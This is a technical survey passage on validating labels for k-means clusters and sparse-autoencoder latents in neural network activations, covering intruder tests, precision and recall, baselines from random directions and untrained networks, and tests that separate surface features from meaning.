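Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the comparison harder by using clusters that already had something in common. They chose 50 neurons at random from one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B and collected up to 4,096 excerpts that strongly activated each one. For each neuron, they used k-means to divide these excerpts into 16 clusters by the activity of the layer's other neurons. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw ten excerpts from each of two clusters and had to say which cluster a new excerpt came from.

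Claude was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It couldn't rely on what all the neuron's excerpts shared, but a single word could still be enough to tell the clusters apart. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron that is active on "red", "transparent" and "visibility", among other words, and excerpts can be sorted by those words without any insight into the clusters. The test also used the strongest excerpts in each cluster. In a similar test that compared whole neurons, accuracy dropped noticeably when the excerpts came from the full range of activation.

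They then replaced each cluster's ten excerpts with excerpts that strongly activated the four other neurons closest to it. Accuracy fell to 76.4%. This version is closer to testing a label, because the judge has to recognise members from an indirect description without seeing other members.

When clusters already have labels, the most informative pairs to match are close neighbours. If the judge can't tell two clusters apart, they shouldn't have different labels. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* introduces a related task for topic models, in which people must notice when a set of words mixes different topics.

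### What the judge may be responding to

A judge can find the intruder from cues unrelated to the cluster. Jedryszek and Crook looked for such cues in their own test. Each of their examples was a stretch of 33 amino acids from a protein, centred on the position where the latent was most active. They marked every position where the latent was strongly active. The intruder needed marks too, because otherwise the judge could have identified it by their absence.

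Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's marks from another genuine example instead of placing the right number at random. Genuine examples always have a mark in the middle, which a randomly marked intruder usually would not. They calculated that a rule that used only the positions of the marks would find randomly marked intruders 80.4% of the time. Copying the marks reduced this to 20.4%, close to chance.

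One remaining cue was that the intruder sometimes had an unusual number of marks. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in 48% of the trials where that number stood out and in 32% of the others. The cue added about three percentage points to the judge's overall accuracy of 34.3%.

Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random words in their intruders, so their judges may have spotted some intruders because the highlights looked arbitrary. This is easier to avoid with clusters of words, because every example has exactly one marked word, and in the intruder that word belongs to the other cluster. The marked word should be in the same position in every excerpt.

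A cue can also be a real property of the members but a simpler one than the researcher hoped to test. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a rule that compared only which amino acids were marked and ignored everything around them. It found 36.3% of the intruders, slightly more than Claude did, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder and the genuine examples had the same most common marked amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 15.3%, no better than guessing.

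So Claude was recognising amino acids, with no sign that it recognised their surroundings. The prompt told it to consider the amino acid's identity first, which probably made this worse. In a text cluster, the judge might similarly recognise only the marked word. Testing it on intruders with the same marked word would show whether it also recognises the surrounding text.

A judge can fail for irrelevant reasons too. In an early version of the protein test, Claude could write only 16 tokens per answer, and it scored 17% on 20 latents that were known to respond to a single amino acid. With 512 tokens it scored 97%. Without those 20 easy cases, the low score would have looked like evidence that the latents had no pattern. Two kinds of control are therefore worth adding to any intruder test:

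- groups with an obvious pattern, such as forms of one word, on which the judge should score close to 100%
- groups of five inputs from five different clusters, with one arbitrarily designated as the intruder, on which the judge should score about 20%

Jedryszek and Crook also found that Claude was right 28% of the time when the intruder came first and 40% when it came last. A fixed order would therefore distort the scores, but shuffling the examples prevents the position effect from favouring any particular latent. Even with all these precautions, a high score doesn't show that training produced the pattern, since networks with scrambled weights can also yield latents that track one amino acid.

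### Predicting which inputs are members

To test the label itself, the judge reads it and then decides which of a set of new inputs fit it. Paulo and Belrose describe two versions for SAE latents. In detection, the judge decides whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt, and in fuzzing, whether it is active on a highlighted word. Fuzzing suits clusters of words better, because one excerpt can contain words from many clusters.

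Two numbers describe the result:

recall = members that fit the label / all members

precision = members that fit the label / all inputs that fit the label

In the parcel company's data, the label "broken glass" fits 400 of the cluster's 5,000 messages and 1,600 messages elsewhere. Its recall is therefore 8% and its precision is 400/2,000, or 20%.

A label can have high precision on a balanced test but very low precision on the full dataset. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 members among a million inputs, and the label fits 90% of the members and 10% of everything else. In a test with 100 members and 100 non-members, the label would fit 90 members and 10 non-members, a precision of 90%. In the full dataset, it fits 900 members and 99,900 non-members, so its precision is 900/100,800, or about 0.9%. An input that fits the label is still about nine times as likely as a random input to be a member.

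The share of non-members that fit the label matters far more here than recall does:

| Non-members that fit the label | Number of them | Precision, with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A small sample isn't enough to tell the lower rows of this table apart. If a judge reads 1,000 random non-members and none of them fits the label, the true share that fits could still be 0.3%. That would mean about 3,000 false fits in the full dataset and a precision of only 23%. When precision matters, it's better to have a language model apply the label to 100,000 or more random inputs, then count how many of the inputs that fit are members.

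Near misses need a separate score in this test, because counting them as random non-members would make precision look worse than it is, and leaving them out would hide the most informative mistakes.

A label can be correct and still have low precision. K-means puts each input in only one cluster, so it may spread inputs that share a property over many clusters. If ten clusters of equal size contain all the cricket scores in a dataset and nothing else, "cricket scores" correctly describes each cluster, but its precision for any one of them is 10%. The researcher can look for narrower labels that distinguish the ten clusters, or test the broad label on all ten together.

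One of Jedryszek and Crook's latents shows the trade-off in real data. It was active only on the amino acid histidine, so the label "histidine" has a recall of 100%. But it was active on only 0.3% of the histidines in the data, which makes the label's precision 0.3%. Their fuller description placed the histidine in a particular three-part sequence, histidine–arginine–aspartate. The latent was active at nine of the 23 places where this sequence occurred, and those nine were 53% of the places where it was active at all. The narrower label therefore has a precision of 39% and a recall of 53%. (Their tables give the two measures the other way round, because they treat the latent as a detector of the amino acid.)

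They also tested the two halves of each label separately. For all 17 latents that passed the intruder test, the label named the right kind of amino acid. They tested the part about its surroundings by comparing the places where the latent was active with other occurrences of the same amino acid, and this part passed in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. The same approach works for a label like "team totals in cricket reports". Comparing those totals with other numbers in cricket reports tests the words "team totals", and comparing them with team totals from other sports tests the word "cricket".

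### Starting from known concepts

Goldberg and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with concepts that people had already marked in photographs and texts and looking for a k-means centre that detected each one. They ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on the activations of image patches or words. For each concept, they chose the centre that detected it best on one part of the data, then tested that centre on another part. They counted a photograph as containing the concept if its highest-scoring patch passed a threshold.

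Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The label with 90% recall and 0.9% precision would have an F1 of 0.02. These are the results with activations from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that handles both images and text:

| Data | K-means centre, random patch or word | K-means centre, highest-scoring one | Direction trained on the concept, highest-scoring one |
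|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (students' essays) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The cluster centres did nearly as well as directions trained on concept labels, even though k-means used no labels. The centres did better on objects than on materials or emotions.

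This is good evidence that k-means can find centres for many concepts that people would name. It is weaker evidence about a typical centre, because Goldberg and colleagues used the known answers to pick the best of 1,000 centres for each concept. The table could look the same even if most of the other centres had no clear meaning. Rumbelow's AxBench test has the same limitation. Goldberg and colleagues also tested fairly common concepts, since each had to appear in at least 100 samples, and COCO contributed only 5,000 photographs. High precision would be harder to achieve for a cluster that contains one input in a thousand.

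Detection usually worked best with a threshold so high that only 5% to 10% of the patches or words showing the concept passed. Lower thresholds let in too many that didn't show it. For a cluster, it's therefore worth measuring the label's precision at several levels of similarity to the centre and recording the lowest level at which the label still works.

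## Comparing with random baselines and other datasets

A label can pass all these tests without showing that its cluster is special. If centres placed almost anywhere among the activations gave lists of inputs that were just as easy to label, a convincing list would be weak evidence that k-means had found a natural group, or that the encoder had learned one. Researchers check this by repeating the inspection on random directions, arbitrary centres or untrained networks, where they expect to find nothing special. They also repeat it on other datasets, because a label may fit only the texts or photographs in the original dataset.

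### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They represented each sentence by its activation at the marker token BERT places at the start of every input, then listed the ten sentences on which a neuron had its highest values. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

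For neuron 221, three of the collections gave clear but unrelated patterns:

| Collection | Some of the top sentences | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | What do songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean? | questions about song meanings |
| Wikipedia passages | A stadium plan in June 2006, an air battle in September 1940, a record contract in August 2010 | events with exact dates |
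| Novels | Characters take out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie | taking out an object |

The network was the same each time. Someone with only the Quora questions would have written down the first label and had no reason to doubt it.

### Random directions did as well as neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common such patterns were by mixing three kinds of list: the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, and ten sentences chosen at random. Two annotators read each list and recorded any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the list was random.

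| Kind of list | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. Neurons showed no sign of being easier to interpret than random directions, though with so few lists, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

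Whether the evidence that neurons encode concepts looks strong depends on the baseline. Neurons lead by 66 points against random sentences, but the lead disappears against random directions. *PhysSAE* has a similar example from networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a concept's values across positions is a poor baseline there because it destroys the smoothness that even an untrained network's activations have, so every smooth concept beats it easily.

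Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual. But the figure depends on the annotators. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, and knowing the collection may have influenced what they looked for.

### Why almost any direction gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators who see patterns that aren't there, but mostly to the way BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy largely separate regions of the activation space, and a simple linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, a property called local coherence. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from a few small neighbourhoods at the edge of a collection, so they have features in common. In another collection,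 the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood and share different features.

They tested this by comparing each top sentence's similarities to its ten nearest neighbours with its similarities to the other top sentences. If the top sentences were all near neighbours, the two distributions would overlap almost completely and the score would be close to 1. The average score was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. That difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but both scores are close to zero, so the test doesn't show that local coherence explains most of the patterns.

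Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions that were furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 of the 768 lists. These questions resemble hubs, the points that appear in many lists of nearest neighbours. They don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of questions.

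Some directions did have a consistent meaning, but most of the trends visible in one collection didn't hold in all four. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, when chance would give almost none.

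That study did not examine cluster centres. But if the space is locally coherent, with similar inputs lying together throughout, the inputs nearest almost any populated point will look alike, whether the point is a k-means centre or a random choice. This effect could well be stronger for points than for directions, because the inputs nearest a point all come from around one place. Rumbelow's exemplars are consistent with this, since the best of them detected named concepts well even though they are arbitrary activations.

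A label can be accurate even when the point it describes was chosen at random. If the nearest neighbours of a random activation are all cricket scores, "cricket scores" correctly describes that neighbourhood, but this does not show that the encoder has a separate category centred there.

### Another dataset can change the label

Image networks show the same dependence on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect, a tool that labels a neuron with the concept that best matches the image regions where it is active. They labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two collections of photographs in which people had marked the objects. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

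Some of this comes from differences in the objects each collection contains. Dogs appear in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other, and a labelling tool is limited to the labels in the collection it uses. A neuron might also respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that the label from one collection usually scored below NetDissect's threshold on the other, so most of the neurons didn't simply have two good labels.

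Cluster centres have an advantage over neurons in this kind of test, because a centre has a location and the researcher can check whether the new dataset has any inputs there. A neuron has a top ten in every dataset, even if all ten values are low. Across Bolukbasi and colleagues' neurons and pairs of datasets, the range of the top ten values in one dataset overlapped with the range in the other only 38% of the time, so they were often comparing strong examples with weaker ones. Suppose the original ten nearest inputs have centred cosines of about 0.8 with the centre, and the ten nearest in a new dataset have about 0.3. A different theme in the new list doesn't refute the label, because those inputs are much farther from the centre. If the new cosines are also about 0.8 and the theme changes, the label was wrong or too narrow.

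### Networks that have learned nothing

Random directions in a trained network still depend on what the network has learned, so an untrained network is a more demanding baseline. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as code, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them. In a model this small, automatic scores for the labels also distinguished the trained network from the random one.

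Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that this separation shrinks in larger models. They compared five versions of the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Initial | all weights, exactly as they were before training |
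| Re-randomised | all weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | all weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and final activations into predictions |
| Control | the weights are trained, but each occurrence of a token enters the network as a new random vector |

They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for every latent and tested the labels by fuzzing, which means judging whether a label fits the tokens highlighted in new excerpts. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower.

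The control helps to explain this result. Its weights are trained, but it breaks the link between each token and its vector, and its latents no longer get good labels. Since the random versions keep that link, consistent token vectors are enough to produce latents with good labels, even if the rest of the network has learned nothing.

The latents that Heap and colleagues print from random networks show how this happens. One, from a network at initialisation, was most active on "trainers", and its top examples were about tennis club staff, devices for practising medical procedures, and running shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi city, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. A third was active on the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname of the writer Sergei Dovlatov. Each list has an obvious pattern that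 a judge could easily recognise in new examples, but the pattern is a shared string of letters rather than a shared meaning.

Heap and colleagues object to average scores, which count a latent that is active on one token as much as one that responds to an idea in many different wordings. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

### Token entropy

One simple number did separate their trained and random networks. Token entropy measures how widely a list is spread over different tokens:

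H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

For a list of nearest inputs, pₜ is the share of inputs whose marked token is t. (Heap and colleagues weight each token by the latent's activation on it, but for a cluster it is simpler to count every input once.) With 20 nearest inputs:

| Marked tokens | Token entropy |
|---|---|
| the same token 20 times | 0 bits |
| one token 10 times and 10 other tokens once each | 2.7 bits |
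| 20 different tokens | 4.3 bits |

The maximum is log₂ of the list's length, so only lists of the same length are comparable.

In the trained Pythia models, token entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond less to individual words. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Entropy was highest in the control, whose latents had no usable labels, because a list of unrelated tokens is as varied as a list of synonyms. High entropy is therefore interesting only if the label also predicts new examples. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels, and only the trained network had a group of latents with both high entropy and high label scores.

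Entropy can overstate how much the tokens in a list vary. Tokenisers often treat "small", "Small" and "small" after a space as different tokens, so a list made up equally of four such forms has an entropy of 2 bits although it contains one word. Converting everything to lower case and removing spaces first avoids this. Entropy also doesn't account for letters that different tokens share. Some of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found had high entropy but responded only to fragments of words.

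Low entropy is common in trained networks too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared activations of words in context with activations of single tokens alone, and found that the closest match was often nearly the current token. In layer 8 of GPT-2, a single token without context could activate 76% of the latents. The inputs nearest a randomly chosen activation may therefore share a word for the same reason, which would not be evidence of a learned category.

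### Random parts in the autoencoder

The SAE itself can also be partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and restricted what the SAE could learn. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
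- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine when each latent is active are random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

These are their results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The middle column is the accuracy with which the best single latent predicts a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column scores attempts to edit one fact, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others:

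| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

As a test of label quality, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents from up to 15 top examples, then used the description to distinguish 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

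This last comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. Its encoder, which determines which examples are listed, trains freely. Its directions can also change more than the limit of 0.8 suggests. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a new direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent could therefore start out unrelated to a concept's direction and reach a cosine of 0.6 with it while staying within the limit.

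The frozen encoder is closer to reading a list of top inputs for a random direction. About 30% of its latents had a label accuracy above 0.7, and some of the descriptions were as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This is well below the 82% of random directions for which Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern. The models and methods are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that the annotators only had to find something in common among ten top sentences, while GPT-4o-mini's descriptions had to work on new texts at various levels of activation. Random directions may often have a coherent top ten, but much less often a label that also fits texts with weaker activations.

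Strict tests can clearly separate learned latents from random ones. *RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model that predicts the shapes of proteins, labels a latent only if the latent predicts a known biological annotation on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size does. This rule labels 13.7% of the trained latents and 1.1% of the untrained ones, which leaves most of the trained latents without a label.

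### What random networks preserve

One reply to all these results is that a random network is not an absence of structure. The text that goes into it is already organised, and the network passes much of that organisation on. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few meaningful directions, the columns of a matrix D, in amounts z, plus some noise ε:

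x = Dz + ε

A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but the amounts z stay the same, so two inputs with the same content still get similar activations. Random matrices with many rows also roughly preserve the angles between vectors. A real network has nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations these didn't destroy the structure and may have made it more pronounced.

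The reply works less well where the useful categories aren't visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the pieces' relative positions, and no single symbol in the game record marks it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measures how much structure comes from the input by comparing trained models with randomised versions on three tasks. In the sentiment task, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomly reinitialised copies of itself at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. For the locations of places,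 most of the information was already in the trained token vectors of Pythia-160M. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still explained 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly near the end of the network.

So the reply justifies using a label to describe the inputs, but not the claim that training created the category. If the parcel company's analyst only wants to sort messages by complaint, it doesn't matter whether an untrained network would have grouped them the same way. But if she reports that the refund network has learned to recognise a kind of complaint, she needs to show that an untrained copy doesn't produce the same cluster.

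Different baselines isolate different contributions:

| Baseline | What a better result for the real centres shows |
|---|---|
| Lists of random inputs | The lists have more in common than chance would produce |
| Randomly chosen activations as centres | K-means found better places than an arbitrary choice |
| Untrained layers with trained token vectors | The layers above the token vectors contribute something |
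| A completely untrained encoder | Training contributes something |
| The same architecture trained for another task | This particular training contributes something |

*PhysSAE* uses both untrained networks and networks trained on other physics equations as baselines. For the refund network, a suitable baseline would be a copy trained to predict something unrelated, such as the day a message arrived.

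Randomly rotating all the activations, a baseline that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, is useless for testing lists of nearest inputs because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. After ordinary centring and scaling to length 1, k-means from the same starting points would find the same clusters, and every list would be identical. The rotation can test claims about individual neurons, because it changes every coordinate, and it takes little compute.

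### A blind comparison for cluster centres

No published study seems to have applied these baselines to cluster centres, but the procedure is easy to adapt. A manageable version uses 140 lists:

1. Draw 40 inputs at random and take the centres of the clusters they belong to.
2. Draw 40 more inputs and use their own activations as centres. Leave each of these inputs out of its own list, because its cosine similarity with itself is 1.
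3. Run the whole dataset through an untrained copy of the encoder, prepare and cluster the activations in the same way, and choose 40 centres as in step 1.
4. Print the 20 nearest inputs for all 120 centres, with the same rules for duplicates and context, and add 20 lists of random inputs.
5. Shuffle the lists and have two people read each one without knowing its origin. They write a label or "no common pattern".
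6. Count a list as labelled if both readers give essentially the same label and it fits at least 16 of the 20 inputs.
7. Test the labels on new inputs, as with any other label.

Because step 1 chooses clusters through random inputs, large clusters are as likely to be represented among the real centres as among the arbitrary ones. Every reader should see all four kinds of list in the same proportions, since readers differ greatly in how readily they find patterns. The lists of random inputs show how often readers accept an accidental pattern.

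Suppose 34 of the 40 real lists get a label and 28 of the 40 lists around arbitrary activations do. The rates are 85% and 70%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15/40 + 0.70 × 0.30/40) = 0.092

The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If real and arbitrary centres were equally easy to label, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. A 95% interval runs from −3 to 33 points, so the result is compatible with both no advantage and a large one. If the true gap is 15 points, the researcher would need about 120 lists of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

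With these figures, a real centre is only 0.85/0.70 = 1.2 times as likely to get a label as an arbitrary one, so a label for a single list is almost no evidence that k-means has found a special place.

Now suppose that 30 of the 40 lists from the untrained encoder get a label, which is 75%. The real lists lead by 10 points, or 1.1 standard errors, so training seems to have made little difference to the number of lists that get a label. Token entropy may still show a difference in what the labels describe. If 26 of the 30 labels from the untrained encoder just name a repeated word, but only nine of the 34 real labels do, then 25 of the 40 real lists have a broader label, compared with four of the 40 untrained ones. That gap is 52.5 points, or nearly six standard errors. Readers may guess that the one-word lists come from the untrained encoder, so it is best to calculate the entropy after they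 have finished labelling.

If a language model reads the lists, the researcher can afford many untrained encoders, which need no training and differ only in their random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value for such a comparison:

p = (1 + number of untrained encoders that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of untrained encoders, and the score could be the share of lists with a broad label. If the trained encoder beats all 20 untrained ones, p = 1/21, or 0.048. With five, the lowest possible p is 1/6, so even beating all of them wouldn't be statistically significant.

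The last step is to repeat the inspection on a second dataset, such as customer emails if the first contained chat messages. The centres should stay fixed, and the new activations should be prepared in the same way as the old ones. Each cluster's list should include only new inputs that k-means would assign to that cluster. A new reader then labels these lists without seeing the old labels, and a judge decides whether each cluster's old and new labels mean the same thing. The judge should also be given some pairs of labels from different clusters, to check that the judge doesn't accept every pair.

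Of the 34 labelled clusters, perhaps ten have too few members in the second dataset to fill a list, which leaves their labels untested outside the original data. Of the other 24, 18 keep their label. Comparing this fraction with the same fraction for the arbitrary centres shows whether the real centres keep their labels more often.

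## Telling surface features from meaning

A label can fit every input in the list, work on a second dataset and still name the wrong property, because two properties may occur together in both datasets. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical cluster of first names of players in the German football team, all at the start of a sentence. Four descriptions fit it: German, football, first names and first word of the sentence. The list doesn't show which of these properties an input needs to join the cluster, and reading more members won't help if they all have all four. Most people would still write "German footballers", because that is the most informative description and nothing in the list contradicts it.

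Inputs that have the surface feature or the meaning, but not both, help tell the two apart. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster of superlative adjectives ending in "-est". Two useful test words are "forest", which has the ending but isn't a superlative, and "worst", which is a superlative without the ending. If "forest" belongs to the cluster and "worst" doesn't, the right label is "words ending in -est".

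A label that names a surface feature is good unless the cluster depends on something else. For the parcel company's cluster, the analyst would have learned much more about the refund predictions from the label "opens with an order number" than from "broken glass".

### From word forms to themes

Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 sentences from news articles, kept about 210,000 word occurrences, and sorted the activations from each layer of BERT into 1,000 clusters. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. Three people read 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged whether each cluster was meaningful and whether it still made sense when combined with its sibling, the cluster it would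 merge with next. They could give a cluster several labels.

The annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful, with substantial agreement. But "meaningful" covered any linguistic relation, so a cluster of words beginning with "anti" would have counted. Of their 174 distinct labels, 152 were about meaning and 22 about word form, grammar or position. This doesn't show that most clusters were about meaning, because topics need many more labels than capitalisation does. An automatic check of all 1,000 clusters looked for properties shared by at least 90% of a cluster's words. Part of speech met this threshold in 30% of clusters and capitalisation in 23%, but clusters that share a surface feature can also share a meaning, as a cluster of German place names would.

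Dalvi and colleagues' selection of words also favoured themes. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, so no cluster could contain hundreds of occurrences of one word, as the "in" clusters from Qwen2.5-7B did.

Form and meaning can be hard to separate, as one pair of sibling clusters shows. Both contained decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other sums of money. The number 9.6 could be in either, so BERT was not grouping by the digits alone. It may still have relied on the next word, since "percent" or "billion" would be enough to tell the two apart.

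Dalvi and colleagues found mostly clusters based on word form in the lower layers and more clusters based on meaning in the higher layers. People labelled clusters only from the last layer, so the comparison between layers relies on automatic matches with existing categories.

The balance between form and meaning also differs between models, as Shafran and colleagues found with their mixtures of factor analysers. Such a mixture describes an activation x in region k as

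x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are the directions in which its members mainly differ, z is how far x lies along each direction, and ε is noise. K-means finds only the centre. Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, each on 100 million activations, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-5-mini read 25 likely contexts from each sampled region. It called the region narrow if the contexts shared a word, phrase or structure, and broad if the words varied within a theme. A narrow region in Llama centred on the word "National", and a broad one covered film genres. Gemma's regions were more often narrow, and increasingly so as the number of regions grew, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention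 may be responsible. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't settle the cause, but it does show that the kind of cluster found in one model is not a reliable guide to the kind found in another.

The sample size is unclear. Shafran and colleagues state that they took 250 regions from each of the 12 mixtures, which would make 3,000, but they also give the total as 600. If 600 is correct, each mixture contributed about 50 regions, and a share of 50% within one mixture would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

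Both GPT-5-mini and the human annotators could answer "no pattern", but they rarely did, and Shafran and colleagues left that answer out of their results. Without lists from random points for comparison, the rarity of that answer is weak evidence that nearly every region has a pattern, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns in most lists from random directions.

People found it easy to tell narrow from broad. Three annotators agreed on all 29 regions they checked, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them. This is unsurprising, since anyone can see whether a word repeats. They found it much harder to judge whether a pattern depended on meaning. For each direction in W_k, annotators read the 12 contexts furthest along it at either end and labelled the pattern semantic or syntactic. The instructions told them to imagine paraphrasing the sentences and ask whether the pattern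 would survive. On 58 directions, the average agreement between annotators was κ = 0.29, where

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both answers were equally common, an agreement score of 0.29 would mean that two people agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The people making these judgments were all graduate students in language processing. Their difficulty agreeing is a good reason to run the paraphrases through the encoder instead of imagining the results.

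A region can be narrow in wording and still be partly organised by meaning. One of Gemma's regions centred on "developing", and its directions seemed to separate developing symptoms, developing countries and the development of drugs. "The word 'developing'" is the right label for that centre, but this does not mean that the model fails to distinguish the word's different uses. A theme can also extend over several regions. For 61% of 670 regions, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme.

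### Measuring how much context matters

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs no human or language model as judge. They reason that a response to one word depends on little else, while a response to an idea usually depends on a longer stretch of text. For a latent with value z at the last token of a passage, they compute

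J_t = ‖∂z/∂x_t‖²

p_t = J_t / Σₛ Jₛ

H = −Σₜ p_t log₂ p_t

Here x_t is the input vector for token t, and J_t measures how strongly a small change to x_t would alter z. The nonlocality H has the same form as token entropy but measures how influence is spread over positions in the text. It ranges from 0 bits, if all the influence comes from one token, to 7 bits, if all 128 tokens in the passage have equal influence. Lin and colleagues average H over the 32 passages that activate the latent most.

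In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name "Robert" had a nonlocality near the bottom of the scale. A latent for words that introduce relative clauses had 3.2 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty had 5.0, the same as an even spread over 32 tokens. Nonlocality rises from the first layers to the middle of the network, so only values from the same layer are comparable.

To apply the measure to a cluster, the researcher can replace z with (a · c)/‖c‖, the scalar projection of a centred activation a onto the cluster's centre c. Lin and colleagues note that the measure extends to any linear subspace of activations, although they validated it only on latents.

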